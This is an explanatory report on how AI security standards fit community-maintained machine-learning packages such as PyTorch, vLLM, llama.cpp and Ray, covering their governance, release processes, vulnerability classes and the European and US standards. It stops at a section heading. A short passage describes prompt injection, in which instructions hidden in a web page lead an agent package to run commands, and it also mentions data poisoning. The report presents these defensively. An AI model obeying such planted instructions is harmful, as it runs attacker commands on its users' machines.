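# Applying AI security standards to community-maintained open-source machine-learning packages

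## How community-maintained AI packages are built, governed and released

Most AI systems depend on open-source packages, which are software that others can install and build on under licences that let anyone read, change and share the code. Examples include PyTorch, a toolkit for training neural networks; scikit-learn, which offers statistical methods such as regression and clustering; and llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers. Their contributors range from volunteers to salaried engineers at competing chip makers. The licences almost always disclaim any warranty, and a company that builds such a package into its product usually has no contract with anyone who wrote it.

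Security standards don't fit community projects well because they mostly address an organisation that owns a product, decides when to release it and can sign a declaration about it. In a community project, different people often hold these responsibilities, and sometimes nobody can sign.

### The layers of an AI application

A hospital might run a chatbot on its own machines to answer staff questions. Each question passes through several pieces of software, each typically from a different project.

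| Layer | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Checks who is asking and sends the request to a suitable model | LiteLLM |
| Inference server | Loads a model and answers many users at once | vLLM |
| Model file | Holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produced | Safetensors, a file format and the package that reads it |
| Training framework | Supplies the building blocks of neural networks and adjusts their weights from data | PyTorch |
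| Numerical library | Does arithmetic on large arrays of numbers | NumPy |

The layers overlap. vLLM runs on top of PyTorch, so a hospital that uses vLLM installs a training framework even if it never trains a model. llama.cpp spans several layers, with its own numerical library (ggml), file format and server. Each package also depends on other packages, most of which the hospital's engineers never chose and may never have heard of.

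### Who does what in a project

Contributors offer code to a project, and maintainers decide which changes to accept and what to release. One vLLM version from August 2026 contained 584 commits, or recorded changes, from 270 contributors, 76 of them new to the project, according to vLLM's *Release v0.28.0*. Every contribution needs a maintainer's attention, and vLLM releases a version about every two weeks, so this comes to roughly forty commits a day.

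A foundation is a non-profit body that can hold a project's name, receive money and pay shared costs such as test machines, but it rarely writes much of the code. A package repository is the site from which users install finished versions. For Python packages this is normally the Python Package Index (PyPI), which publishes whatever a project's account holder uploads, without first reviewing the code. The integrator is the company or public body that builds the package into its own product or service, like the hospital above. These roles grew out of how people work, before European product law attached different duties to them.

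### Four forms of control

In the simplest arrangement, a package belongs in practice to one person. llama.cpp began this way in March 2023, when the programmer Georgi Gerganov published a way to run a language model on a MacBook. "This was hacked in an evening", he wrote in the original description (quoted in Willison, 2026, *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*). In such a project, one person reviews the changes, holds the passwords and decides whether to answer a bug report. If that person loses interest, others may copy the code and continue under a new name, but nobody can force the original author to hand over the old name.

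llama.cpp has since outgrown that form. On 20 February 2026 Gerganov and his team joined Hugging Face, a company that runs a widely used site for sharing AI models and that already employed two of llama.cpp's core contributors. The team would still spend all of its time on the project, according to Hugging Face's *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026). The employer may soon change hands. In September the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, as its chief executive announced in Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, with a promise that the platform would stay open to every model builder and every make of chip. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report that Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, summarised.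 As of 4 December the deal had not closed, and Nvidia was still aiming for the first half of 2027, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported. So Hugging Face employs llama.cpp's maintainers today, and within months they may work for an Nvidia subsidiary.

scikit-learn spreads its money and its authority more widely. It started in 2007 as a student's summer project, and researchers at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, took over its leadership in 2010. Nineteen people are now maintainers, by the list in scikit-learn's *About us*. In 2023 Inria spun off a company, Probabl, which took on the maintainers whom Inria had employed. Probabl's staff now include seven of the nineteen. Nvidia employs another full-time, and the consultancy Quansight Labs funds one more, as scikit-learn's *Institutional support* records. For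 the other ten the project names no current funder. Donations go to NumFOCUS, a charity in Texas that acts as fiscal sponsor, meaning that it receives and manages money for a project that has no legal existence of its own. NumFOCUS does not decide what goes into the code. The maintainers do, under the project's own governance rules.

Public money also matters to scikit-learn. *Public-private funding models in open source software development* (2024), a case study that draws on 25 interviews with the project's maintainers and funders, covers research grants, company sponsorship and a €32 million grant from France's AI strategy. Because Probabl employs so many of the maintainers, it risks crowding out everyone else. Gaël Varoquaux, who helped found both scikit-learn and Probabl, writes in *promoting open source from inria to probabl* that the company tries to avoid this. He says one of its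 first acts was to apply for a grant to pay a developer at Quansight, with none of the money passing through Probabl. This is a founder's own account, though the current list of funders does show money arriving by several routes.

Meta created PyTorch and in 2022 handed it to the new PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The PyTorch Foundation now also hosts vLLM, Safetensors, DeepSpeed, Ray and Helion, according to Simpson (2026) in *Building the Open Intelligence Layer*. Companies pay fees to join as members, but the projects' maintainers make the technical decisions. Most of the engineers are employed outside the foundation. Staff of IBM, Meta and Hugging Face together wrote PyTorch's *Hardware-Agnostic Models in vLLM*, from September 2026. Two months later, the engineers who presented vLLM developments at a meeting in Singapore came from Nvidia, Alibaba Cloud and Inferact,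 a start-up founded by vLLM's creators (Simpson, 2026, *vLLM Singapore Meetup*). A project with this many employers behind it can survive the loss of one, but no single employer could order all of its maintainers to, say, fill in a compliance file.

LiteLLM, the gateway in the table, is an example of the remaining form. A small company, BerriAI, develops it, publishes most of the code for free and sells an enterprise edition with additional features. Outsiders contribute, but the company's employees decide which changes to accept. A standard is easiest to apply in this case because there is an identifiable firm to contact, and it has customers. However, the firm's income depends on keeping some functions out of the free edition, and these may include ones that a security department wants, such as audit logs.

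### How many people depend on how few

Open-source packages generally do not report installations, so every usage figure is a proxy. llama.cpp had about 123,500 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub in August 2026, according to its official site, but stars measure interest more than use. Its engine also powers Ollama, LM Studio and Jan, three popular programs for running models at home or in an office, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants* (2026). This is a better sign of dependence, because a fault in llama.cpp reaches the users of all three programs, many of whom have probably never heard of it.

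Hugging Face's usage gives a rough idea of how many people need such software. By Huang's figures, more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models, and more than 200,000 companies find or deploy models there. These figures describe the whole platform, and Nvidia has a commercial reason to present them well, so they are not a reliable upper bound on that number. By comparison, scikit-learn has nineteen maintainers, fewer than half of them with a funder that the project names. In 2024 its sponsorship profile, ecosyste.ms' *scikit-learn*, described the library as "maintained by only a handful of people" and listed seven current sponsors on GitHub.

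Even a well-funded project accumulates more issue reports than it can handle. Simpson reports that PyTorch closed over 3,000 open issues in a single month of 2026, many of them old issues about TorchScript, an ageing part of the package. The foundation rightly presents this as an achievement, but it came only after a large backlog had built up.

### From a proposed change to a stable release

PyTorch documents its releases in unusual detail, and version 2.14, with a release day of 2 September 2026, makes a good example.

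A contributor to PyTorch opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. A maintainer responsible for that part of the code reviews it and approves it or asks for changes. Meanwhile, continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests every proposed change to check that the new code works and breaks nothing else. Once the maintainer has approved the change and the tests have passed, it enters the main branch, the shared copy of the code that developers build on. It then goes out in the next nightly build, a version of the latest code that the project automatically publishes each day for early users.

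The deadline for new features in PyTorch 2.14 was 7 August, according to the timetable posted with the first release candidate (PyTorch, 2026). The following week, the release engineers copied the code into a separate release branch. They normally branch from a version that has passed a core set of tests, and the nightly builds should also be passing. The engineers then stabilise the release branch while everyone else continues working on the main branch.

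PyTorch's release manual, *Release Compatibility Matrix*, sets out the rules for changing a release branch. The branch accepts fixes but generally no new features. A fix must first be accepted into the main branch. Its author then opens a second pull request against the release branch, a procedure called cherry-picking. The author must give a reason from a short list, such as fixing a regression (something that used to work and has stopped working), and the release engineers review the fix again. If someone later withdraws the original fix from the main branch, it must also be removed from the release.

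A release candidate is a version for final testing, which becomes the stable release if no serious fault turns up. An engineer with the necessary permission marks a point in the release branch, which starts builds for the various operating systems and chips. The files go to a test channel, where anyone can install them with one command. The first candidate for 2.14 came out in the week of 10 August, and the timetable put the final one in the week of 24 August. Outsiders therefore had about three weeks to test the version before its release, but only the last week or so with the files that would ship.

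Before building the final release candidate, the engineers must close or postpone every open issue for that version and deal with every pending cherry-pick. Afterwards, they measure performance, confirm the fixes and check the files that will go to PyPI. Any change at this point requires a new candidate and another round of long tests, so the release managers reject nearly everything except fixes for faults such as crashes, silently wrong results and large memory leaks. They then promote the candidate to stable release, the version the project recommends for general use. They can upload each version to PyPI only once, so a mistake there requires a new version number.

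If a fault is found after a release, PyTorch can publish a patch release, which takes four to five weeks. Only the latest version gets one. The criteria for a patch release cover whether core functions have broken and whether users have a workaround, but they don't list security flaws separately.

Release frequency varies widely between projects, and it is rising. PyTorch released a version about every three months in 2024 and 2025 and plans one every eight weeks in 2026. vLLM releases every two weeks, which leaves far less time for outside testing. llama.cpp only reached version 1.0.0 on 13 November 2026, after three and a half years. EconoTimes' *Hugging Face team releases llama.cpp with firmer version rules* (2026) reported that, with this release, the team promised to change the first digit of the version number whenever an update is incompatible with programs built on the old one. Integrators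 rely on such signals to decide whether an update is safe to install quickly.

Scikit-learn also depends on donated infrastructure. GitHub and CircleCI provide the computing time for its CI, and the software company Anaconda stores its nightly builds.

### Standards, conformity assessment and testing bodies

A standard is a document that sets out requirements agreed by a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the European institute ETSI. Some requirements apply to the product, which must, for example, verify an update before installing it. Others apply to the organisation behind the product, where someone must, for example, receive and act on reports of security flaws. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer's contract requires it.

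Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product meets the requirements. The assessor first defines what the claim covers, including the exact version, then collects evidence such as test results, design documents and records of past practice, and compares it with each requirement. For many products the maker may do this itself and sign a declaration, but the law or the customer requires an outside body for others.

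A testing body is a government agency, an accredited laboratory or an independent audit group that examines software it did not write. Accreditation means that a national authority has checked the laboratory's competence. The testing body's report describes the tests it ran on one version of the software and the results. A certificate goes further because the issuing body vouches that the product meets the standard, often on condition that the holder keeps it compliant.

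Community packages can release new versions faster than a laboratory can examine them. A laboratory that needed two months to examine PyTorch 2.14 would finish at about the time 2.15 came out, and vLLM would have published four new versions in the same period. Finding someone who can sign for a package is even harder. In the case of scikit-learn, NumFOCUS handles donations but does not direct the code, and Probabl employs seven of the maintainers but has no authority over the other twelve. A maintainer who signed personally would be vouching for the future work of colleagues they cannot instruct.

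## The security weaknesses of machine-learning packages

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the software should prevent, such as reading another user's data or running commands on the machine. Most publicly known vulnerabilities have a severity score out of ten and a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies them in an international catalogue. An advisory lists the affected versions and any fix.

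The advisories for machine-learning packages mostly describe familiar programming mistakes. A standard would have to address at least four: model files that can run code, memory errors, servers that are unsafe on an open network, and unsafe code copied between projects. An attacker who steals a maintainer's password can publish a malicious release without exploiting any of these flaws, so stopping that attack requires other defences.

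### Model files that run code

Programs save a trained model to a file and later rebuild it in memory. The rebuilding step is called deserialisation, and Python's standard tool for both steps is pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to reconstruct the saved object. These instructions can import and call almost any function on the machine, which makes it possible to rebuild complicated objects but also lets an attacker write a file that runs system commands. The commands run while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model.

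PyTorch's usual file format relies on pickle. To make loading safer, the project added an option called `weights_only`. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) explains that this option uses a restricted reader, which accepts only tensors (the arrays of numbers that hold the weights) and simple values such as text, and imports nothing else during loading. Users then have to get the code that defines the model's structure from somewhere else, and if they copy it from a stranger, they are still running untrusted code.

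In April 2025 an advisory disclosed a flaw in the `weights_only` option itself, CVE-2025-32434. The researcher Ji'an Zhou had found that a crafted file could run commands even with the option on. Zhou's report, reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, notes that PyTorch's security page described this way of loading as safe, so cautious users were relying on it. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 and affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw and turned the option on by default.

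Zhou found another vulnerability, which became public in January 2026. The restricted reader did not check parts of the file properly, so a malicious file could corrupt the program's memory and perhaps run code, according to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026). Version 2.10.0 fixed the flaw. An assessor who notes that a product loads models with `weights_only` therefore learns little without the version number.

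Safetensors does not use pickle. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each tensor, followed by the raw numbers. It contains no instructions for Python to carry out. Hugging Face developed the format and contributed it to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026 (Linux Foundation, *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project*, 2026). The format can still have milder flaws. The main finding of Trail of Bits' audit, *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), was that the safetensors reader did not thoroughly check the header against the size of the data. Someone could append data to make a file that was valid in two formats at once, and two programs could then read it as two different models.

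Like `weights_only`, safetensors leaves the model's structure to separate code. Many users would rather load a complete model from one file, and some packages promise to do this securely. Digregorio and colleagues examined two of them: Skops, a package for saving scikit-learn models, and the "safe mode" of Keras, a toolkit for building neural networks. They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let a model file run code. Both packages describe the model in JSON, a text format that contains no executable code, but their loaders turn the text back into Python objects, so a description that names a dangerous function can be as harmful as a pickle file.

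Keras first responded by restricting imports to a list of trusted modules. The researchers got around this with Keras's own functions, including one that turns off safe mode. Google's security team, which handles reports for Keras, told them that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary. It wrote, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code". The Keras maintainers disagreed and fixed the next flaw.

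The problem also occurs in data that few people think of as code. GGUF, llama.cpp's file format, can include a chat template, a text pattern for laying out a conversation. A malicious template could run commands on SGLang, an inference server, according to the description of CVE-2026-5760 cited in *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026).

Scanners catch some malicious files. Hugging Face checks uploads with several scanners, which Digregorio and colleagues tested some weeks after the team's findings became public. Hugging Face labelled two malicious Skops files "Safe" overall because none of the scanners supported the format. It also labelled harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a small custom function. Users probably trust such labels more than they should. In a small survey by the same team, 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models rated their comfort with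 loading a shared Keras model at 4.5 out of ten with safe mode off and 7.8 with it on. The number who worried about code execution fell from 44 with safe mode off to 8 with it on.

Maintainers can prevent some unsafe model loading, but not all of it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) identified 533 places where code that builds on AI packages loaded models unsafely. In 272 of them, the code called a function that offered no safeguard, and only the package's maintainers can add one. In the other 261, programmers had left out or disabled an existing safeguard. Safe defaults would help when programmers leave a safeguard out, as PyTorch's new default does for anyone on version 2.6.0 or later, but maintainers can't stop programmers from disabling one.

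### Memory errors in native code

Python checks that a program stays within the memory it has reserved. The fast parts of machine-learning packages are mostly native code, written in languages such as C++, where the programmer has to write those checks. For example, a model file might list its size as a million entries. If the program uses that number without checking it and reserves too little space, it can overwrite neighbouring memory, which may crash it or let an attacker take control. Reading too far can disclose data stored next to the model, such as another user's prompt.

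llama.cpp is written largely in C++ and reads files that strangers publish, so it is particularly exposed. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* lists several CVEs of this kind. One, from 2025, is a buffer overflow in the code that converts a model's vocabulary into text. Another, CVE-2026-27940, gets around the fix for a 2025 flaw in the GGUF reader by means of an integer overflow, in which a calculated number grows too large for its storage and wraps round to a small one. The program then reserves too little memory. A third lets a malicious file make Ollama, which uses llama.cpp's engine, read beyond the end of its data while it compresses a model.

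Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of odd or malformed inputs and watches for faults, is well suited to finding such errors. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) fuzzed PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle and found 13 unknown bugs. Most were silent memory errors, which ordinary tests easily miss because the program keeps running. The study varied the settings of individual mathematical operations and did not test the packages with malformed model files. Its result shows that fuzzing can find memory errors in mature packages, but it can't be used to estimate how many remain in the file readers.

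### Servers exposed to a network

Ray is a package that runs users' programs across a cluster, a group of machines that work together. For years it had no built-in authentication, so anyone who could reach its job interface over a network could run any program on the cluster. This behaviour is well known, but there is strong disagreement about whether it is a flaw. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* marks it "Disputed" and notes the vendor's position that Ray is only meant for strictly controlled networks.

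Anyscale, the vendor that sells a hosted version of Ray, argued in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that Ray's whole purpose is to run other people's code. It placed the security boundary outside the cluster, which makes the cluster's operator responsible for keeping untrusted machines away from it. It wrote that the missing authentication was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". Anyscale also feared that a built-in login would give users false confidence and lead them to neglect the security of the surrounding network, but it accepted that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add authentication later.

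Many operators did not keep their clusters on a controlled network. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described attackers using the disputed behaviour to take over Ray clusters and turn them into a self-spreading botnet. Lumelsky and Elbaz work for Oligo Security, which sells software to detect such attacks. According to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*, Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand when it first discovered the attacks. The number of servers that attackers took over may be far smaller.

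Anyscale added token authentication, which requires a shared secret, in version 2.52.0 in November 2025, but left it off by default. A new CVE entry soon described that default as a vulnerability and scored it 9.3. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that the CVE Program withdrew the entry in December, both because the behaviour was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model and because the entry conflicted with the 2023 one, which remains in the catalogue.

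Anyscale did not dispute another flaw in Ray, which it fixed in version 2.52.0. Before then, if a developer running Ray on a laptop visited a malicious web page, the page could run commands on the laptop without the developer's knowledge. According to *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw in August 2026 to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal agencies three days to act. In both cases an outsider can run commands through Ray, but a web page was never supposed to reach Ray, whereas Anyscale treats every machine inside the network boundary as authorised to use it.

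A security test needs a threat model, a statement of which attackers and uses a project defends against and which it leaves to users. Suppose a testing laboratory connects to a Ray cluster without a password and successfully runs a job. Ray has worked as intended if the threat model assumes an isolated network, but it has failed badly if the model assumes an office network that hundreds of people share. The laboratory can't tell which result it has until someone decides who may connect. But a standard can't simply adopt each project's own threat model, because a project could then pass any test by declaring the attacks it can't stop out of scope. The standard could also require safe defaults, or at least a prominent warning wherever the defaults depend on a protected network.

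Ray has since moved towards safe defaults. According to its documentation, version 2.59 turns on token authentication by default for clusters on a single machine, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. The maintainers still hold their original position that Ray should run in a controlled network, and according to Ray's security guidance, tokens add to that network control but don't replace it.

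PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, similarly states that its features for spreading work over several machines are for internal communication only. A researcher reported that one of these features would deserialise malicious data, but Tenable's *CVE-2024-48063* notes that several parties disputed the CVE because they considered this intended behaviour.

### Unsafe code copied between projects

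In 2024 Oligo's researchers noticed that Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models, received messages through a convenience function of ZeroMQ, a messaging library. The function passes every incoming message to pickle, so if the network connection is open and has no authentication, anyone who can send a message can run code. Malicious model files exploit the same weakness, but in that case the attacker must persuade someone to download a file.

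Meta replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, published in November 2025, describes how Oligo then found that vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server contained code nearly identical to what Meta had replaced. Engineers had copied files from one project to another with few changes. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server included code from both vLLM and SGLang.

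Each project had to repair the flaw itself, and the repairs differed. vLLM changed its default to a newer engine that doesn't have the flaw. Nvidia added a check that the sender of a message holds a secret key, and Modular switched to a safer message format. When Oligo published its findings, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project, remained vulnerable. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) gives two different severity scores for the original Meta flaw, 6.3 and 9.3.

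Many companies look for known vulnerabilities by comparing a list of the packages in their products with the CVE catalogue. This check misses copied code because the list does not show which files a package has copied from another. A warning about vLLM would therefore not have alerted a company that used only SGLang. Once somebody knows the pattern, they can find the copies fairly easily by searching the source code for the function, but it is harder to make sure that someone searches every project.

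Inference servers also share mistakes for reasons other than copying. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) compared bugs in five engines, including llama.cpp and vLLM, and found similar symptoms and root causes despite the engines' different designs. It covered bugs in general, most of which probably don't affect security. Even so, a maintainer who learns of a flaw in another server has good reason to check their own for it.

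### Flaws in the trained model

Some attacks work even when the packages have no flaws. An adversarial input is an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model gives a wrong answer. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data to change what the model learns. In both cases, PyTorch may carry out every calculation correctly. The fault is in the weights or the data, which PyTorch's maintainers did not produce and usually never see. Updating PyTorch will not repair the model. The model's developer may be able to retrain it, and an integrator can limit the damage, for example by having a person check important decisions.

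PyTorch's security policy advises users to run tools that detect prompt injection, which is text that manipulates a language model into following an attacker's instructions. It also warns that others may be able to recover sensitive training data from a published model.

When a package acts on a model's output, an attacker can exploit the package by manipulating the model. For example, an agent package might run commands written by a language model without checking them. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page the model reads can then get commands run on the user's machine. Maintainers can't make the model immune to manipulation, but they can restrict what the package runs. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that such flaws differ in type from conventional ones and are more often critical. Most other vulnerabilities in software for language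 models looked conventional.

### How often each kind occurs

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 GitHub advisories that mentioned language-model components and were published between January 2025 and January 2026. The advisories covered 99 weakness types. Code injection was the most common, with 24 occurrences, followed by unsafe deserialisation and command injection with 22 each. A second category of command injection had 19. Path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder, occurred 18 times. The study found no new kind of coding flaw specific to language models.

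Of the 162 advisories for packages on PyPI, 100 were rated high or critical in severity, and 30 had no fix when the researchers collected the data.

Shifat and colleagues also read a random sample of 100 advisories closely. Only seven concerned data or model poisoning, and four of those also carried the label for unsafe deserialisation, which maintainers can fix. Poisoning may not be rare, however, because advisories describe faults in packages and a poisoned model would seldom get one.

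Memory errors are missing from the study's ten most common weakness types, probably because of its sample. The advisories came from package registries such as PyPI and npm, which hold mainly Python and JavaScript packages, while many users get C++ projects like llama.cpp elsewhere. The keyword search also returned 35 advisories for packages that had little to do with language models.

Other studies count different things, so their figures can't be added together. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) searched the CVE catalogue for vulnerabilities that would let a malicious model run code in Keras or PyTorch. It found eight, seven of them in Keras, and all seven took effect while a model was being loaded. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) scanned 36,697 Hugging Face repositories that contained custom code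 and found suspicious patterns in 2,824 of them (7.7%). Unsafe deserialisation was the most common pattern across the sites it examined. A suspicious pattern is weaker evidence than a confirmed vulnerability, and this code belonged to people who share models rather than to the packages themselves.

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) sorted security problems that developers had reported in AI projects. It put 229 under code execution, 182 under deployment and infrastructure, and 162 under memory and resources. The last group includes both dangerous memory corruption and programs that run out of memory. Unsafe deserialisation is prominent in several of these counts and would be a sensible place for a standard to start, but the counts don't measure how much harm each weakness causes.

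| Weakness | Who can fix it | Can a test detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model files that run code | Maintainers, with safe loaders and defaults; integrators, by keeping safeguards on and versions current | Partly. A code search finds known unsafe functions, but new ways around a safeguard usually take expert analysis |
| Memory errors in native code | Maintainers | Often, by fuzzing, though a clean result does not prove that none remain |
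| Servers exposed to a network | Maintainers, through authentication and defaults; operators, through network controls | Yes, once a threat model settles who may connect |
| Unsafe code copied between projects | The maintainers of each project, separately | Yes, by searching for a known pattern |
| Adversarial inputs | The model's developer, in part; integrators can limit the damage | Only by testing the model itself |
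| Poisoned training data | The model's developer, by cleaning the data and retraining | Sometimes, by examining the data and the model; testing the package won't reveal it |

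## What the AI security standards require and what organisation they presume

Maintainers can fix many weaknesses in machine-learning packages by changing code or default settings. AI security standards require some of this work, but they also require staff training, incident plans, records and agreements with suppliers. A company can assign these tasks to a department, but in a community project it is often unclear who would do them or who would have the authority to require them.

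### The European standard for AI security

The main European text is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), which was developed from a voluntary UK government code of practice. ETSI also drew on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, and the UK plans to update its code to match.

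EN 304 223 has 72 provisions, grouped under 13 principles that run from the design of an AI system to its end of life. ETSI (2025) announced the same number of provisions for an earlier version in April 2025. Of the 72, 49 contain "shall", which marks a requirement. The other 23 use "should", which marks a recommendation. For example, developers shall publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and they should use independent security testers.

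The standard concentrates on threats specific to AI, such as data poisoning. Its provisions do not mention unsafe deserialisation, memory errors or servers that accept connections without a password, although these cause many of the security problems in machine-learning packages. The closest provision requires AI systems to withstand "unexpected inputs". A malicious model file could count as one, but the provision does not specify a test for assessors to run. ETSI leaves most ordinary software security to training in secure coding and to the "secure software supply chain processes" that developers must follow.

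EN 304 223 is voluntary. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it, but adoption does not turn a standard into law. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations.

A European standard becomes a harmonised standard when the Commission requests it to support a particular law and later cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a product built to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they have evidence to the contrary. EN 304 223 does not give developers this presumption of conformity, even if they meet all 72 of its provisions.

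### The American and international documents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a Secure Software Development Framework, SP 800-218, which covers all kinds of software. The first of its four groups of practices is called "Prepare the Organization". The other three, protecting the code, producing secure releases and responding to vulnerabilities, are closer to what maintainers already do. A 2024 supplement, SP 800-218A, adds practices for generative AI, such as protecting training data and model weights. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI, which applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to organisations that build, use or face attacks from AI. All three documents are voluntary unless a customer or a government contract requires them.

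ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it, but does not certify any particular piece of software. Among other things, the standard requires top management to set an AI policy and review how well the management system works. scikit-learn has no top management in this sense, so it would have to create some before an audit could begin. A company such as Probabl could seek its own certificate, but this would not cover maintainers who work elsewhere. ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance on security threats to AI systems and contains no requirements to certify against. Following either document does not create a legal presumption of conformity with EU law.

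CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies that draft most other harmonised standards, are also working on a cybersecurity standard for the EU's AI Act. Once it is cited in the Official Journal, systems that follow it could be presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements. Those requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, such as some that sort job applications, and fall mainly on the company that provides the finished system. A maintainer of a general-purpose package would encounter them mostly through questions from such companies.

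### Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for hardware and software products, applies in full from 11 December 2027. The Commission has requested 41 standards to support it. Fifteen are horizontal, meaning they apply to products of any type, and 26 are vertical, each covering one type of product. The horizontal standards are appearing as parts of the EN 40000 series.

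| Standard | Original deadline | Deadline in the July 2026 draft | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 40000-1-1, vocabulary | 30 August 2026 | 30 October 2026 | Approved, awaiting publication |
| EN 40000-1-2, principles and risk management | 30 August 2026 | 30 October 2026 | Approved, awaiting publication |
| EN 40000-1-3, vulnerability handling | 30 August 2026 | 30 October 2026 | Draft |
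| EN 40000-1-4, general security requirements | 30 October 2027 | 30 October 2027 | In development |
| Vertical standards | 30 October 2026 | 31 December 2026 | In preparation, with 17 ETSI drafts out for comment |

The original deadlines come from Kokx's *JTC13 WG9 Update* (2025), a presentation on the committee's work, and the later ones from the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending Commission Implementing Decision C(2025)618* (2026). The Commission never formally adopted that draft, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Where the CRA stands today* (2026), an independent guide. However, IBF Solutions' *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that a Commission decision of 10 November extended some horizontal deadlines and all the vertical ones by three months in total. This would move the August deadline to the end of November and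 the October 2026 deadline to the end of January 2027. Both accounts can be true if the November decision replaced the July draft.

In April 2025 the standards bodies promised to deliver their standards at least a year before the Act applied, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Cyber Resilience Act*. But the request they had already accepted set a deadline of 30 October 2027 for the standards on general security requirements, only six weeks before the Act applies in full.

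EN 40000-1-4, the late standard, probably matters most for the code of machine-learning packages. The Commission's list for this part of the work includes secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, a limited attack surface and the absence of known exploitable vulnerabilities. These topics cover Ray's missing password and PyTorch's old loading default much more directly than anything in EN 304 223.

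As of November 2026, the Official Journal had not cited any standard for the Act, so none gave a presumption of conformity. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, expects only one horizontal standard, on vulnerability handling, to be cited. The vertical standards cover products such as browsers, password managers, operating systems and smart-home assistants, but leave out most AI software, including machine-learning frameworks and inference servers. If IBF Solutions is right, a company selling a product based on vLLM could rely on a harmonised standard for vulnerability handling, but would have to show by other means that the product itself is secure.

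### Whether a package counts as an AI system

Before applying EN 304 223 to a package, an assessor has to decide whether the standard covers it. ETSI defines an AI system as one that generates outputs such as content, forecasts or decisions. PyTorch generates none of these until someone uses it to build or run a model. On a strict reading, its maintainers therefore supply a component rather than develop an AI system.

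ETSI's definition of a developer is otherwise broad, covering individuals as well as organisations and open-source models as well as proprietary ones. According to its scope clause, the standard is not designed for academics who build AI systems purely for research, but there is no similar exception for volunteers. A person who trains a model at home and releases it for others to use would count as a developer.

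ETSI acknowledges that some provisions for developers are "less applicable" to systems that involve open-source models, but does not say which. A provision on checking data refers readers to the clause on infrastructure for "relevant provisions for open source", although none of the provisions in that clause mention open source.

Even if package maintainers fall outside the definition, the standard can affect them through integrators. Developers must assess the AI-specific security risks of external components they use. When they work with an external provider, they must carry out due diligence and should ensure that the provider follows EN 304 223. An integrator that treats a community project as a provider may send its maintainers a questionnaire about staff training and incident plans, even though it has no contract with them.

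The wording of several provisions suggests that ETSI had a company in mind. Training must be part of the organisation's existing cybersecurity programme and reach "all staff". Developers must notify the people who run their systems of security updates, but a project with anonymous downloads does not know who those people are. Developers should also help users during a security incident, under a process agreed in contracts, but most users of a community package have no such contract with its developers.

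### Nine requirements applied to a volunteer project

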